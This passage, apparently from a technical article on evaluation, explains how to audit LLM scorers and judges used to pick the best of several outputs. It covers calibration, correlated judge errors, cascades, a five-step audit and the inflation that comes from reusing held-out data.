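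The search they actually ran used a different rule, generating four times as many candidates as an ordinary search and measuring the quarter with the highest predicted speedup, so both searches made the same number of measurements. On three of six tasks, the search with forecasts found a faster kernel and needed substantially fewer measurements to match the ordinary search's best result. The searches tied on one task, and on the other two the ordinary search's best kernel was 5% and 7% faster. On those two tasks, the searches found kernels nearly as fast as their best within the first few steps, so forecasts could add little.

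Khan and colleagues assessed the scorer's confidence separately, on 480 kernels with known speedups. The model that was best at ranking kernels, Gemini 3 Flash, had the worst calibration error, at 0.62. Training that rewarded accurate probabilities only reduced the error of the smaller model used in the search from 0.44 to about 0.34. A team therefore can't rely on a stated confidence of 90% being accurate. But after that training, more confident forecasts almost always had smaller errors, so a team could still use confidence to decide which kernels to measure if it set the threshold using kernels it had already timed.

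In one case, the untrained model gave the highest probability to a speedup of more than four times for a kernel that was only 2% faster than the reference. The forecast was based on the assumption that a standard library function was slow. When a search measures its top-ranked candidates, overestimating a kernel like this wastes only one measurement. Underestimating a kernel is worse because the search never measures it if it ranks too low. The untrained model tended to underestimate the very fastest kernels.

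### Why a second scorer is a weak check

Asking a second model costs less than measuring the outcome, but its agreement with the first is reassuring only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose two scorers each get 20% of yes-or-no verdicts wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of items, and only 6% of those shared verdicts are wrong. If the second scorer repeats 90% of the first one's errors, they agree on 96% of items, and 19% of the shared verdicts are wrong, which is barely better than the 20% error rate of one scorer alone.

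Rao and Callison-Burch found that real scorers are closer to the second case. They checked whether three ordinary language-model judges made the same mistakes as two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. For each decision model, they took the 12 most confident errors on each of seven collections with graded scales. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts and the Decider's in 86.5%, compared with the 50.3% and 47.9% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of the errors.

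Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on collections with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. But disagreement cannot explain the repeated errors on items where all the raters gave the same grade.

Combining scorers gained little accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a cascade, which keeps a cheap scorer's high-confidence verdicts and sends the other cases to a judge. With the three original judges, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the confidence threshold was chosen in hindsight. Taking the median verdict of several judges never gave a clear improvement either. However, cascades often matched the best language-model judge at less than half its cost.

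### An audit in five steps

Suppose the support team wants to generate four replies to each question and send the highest-scoring one. It can check in five steps whether its scorer is good enough for this.

1. **Name the decision.** The team writes down what it will choose, from how many candidates and by which rule, which outcome matters, and how large a loss it can accept. An audit of best-of-4 does not cover filtering replies for training.
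2. **Sample outcomes by group.** The team divides questions into the groups it would use for testing under distribution shift, such as language and topic, and draws some at random from each. Experts grade all four replies to every sampled question. Small groups need extra questions, which the team weights back to their true share in the overall result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that estimates can become biased or unstable when a judge's performance is uneven across the test set.
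3. **Simulate the selection.** The team applies its exact rule to the graded replies, including how it breaks ties. To audit best-of-64 it would need 64 graded replies per question, since a test with four would probably miss faults confined to the highest scores.
4. **Compare with random and perfect choice.** The team calculates recovery and regret, with intervals that resample whole questions. If the score does no better than a random pick, it can stop here.
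5. **Measure the selected set afresh.** The team runs the selection on new questions. Experts grade the chosen reply and a randomly picked one for each question, without knowing which is which.

With 200 grades, the team could use 100 on 25 questions for the simulation and the other 100 on 50 new questions. Suppose the chosen reply is correct and the random one wrong on 20% of the new questions, and the reverse is true on 10%. The estimated gain is 10 percentage points, but its 95% interval extends about 15 points either way, so an audit of this size cannot confirm a modest benefit, though it can detect a harmful scorer.

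For training data, the last step means comparing trained models instead of grading replies, although MATES also measures some documents during the selection itself.

### Reusing held-out outcomes

The fresh outcomes in the fifth step matter most if the team used the old ones to choose its scorer. Suppose it tests 30 scorers on 50 held-out pairs of replies, and every scorer's true accuracy is 70%. Each result has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 30 independent results is on average about two standard errors above the mean, so the winner would appear to be about 83% accurate, but its expected accuracy on new pairs would still be 70%.

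This is the winner's curse again, this time from choosing among scorers rather than responses. More data reduces the inflation, and with 500 pairs the selected scorer would appear to be about 74% accurate. The inflation is also smaller if the scorers make mistakes on the same pairs, because their results then rise and fall together. Using the held-out set to choose a threshold, a weighting or the wording of a judge's prompt inflates the result in the same way.

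The cascades in Rao and Callison-Burch show the effect in real data. When the researchers chose each threshold on the same items they used for testing, cascades that started with Jev beat the best single judge on five of nine collections and trailed it on two. When they chose thresholds on half the items and tested on the other half, averaged over 50 random splits, the cascades beat it on three and trailed it on six. On HelpSteer2, a gain of 0.6 points became a loss of 0.9. Choosing on only half the data probably produced somewhat worse thresholds, so reusing the test items may not account for the whole difference.

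Repeated splitting gives a fairer comparison when measurements are scarce. But if the team keeps revising its scorer after seeing the results, those results also influence its choice. The team should therefore set aside some outcomes and look at them only once, after settling on a scorer and a rule.
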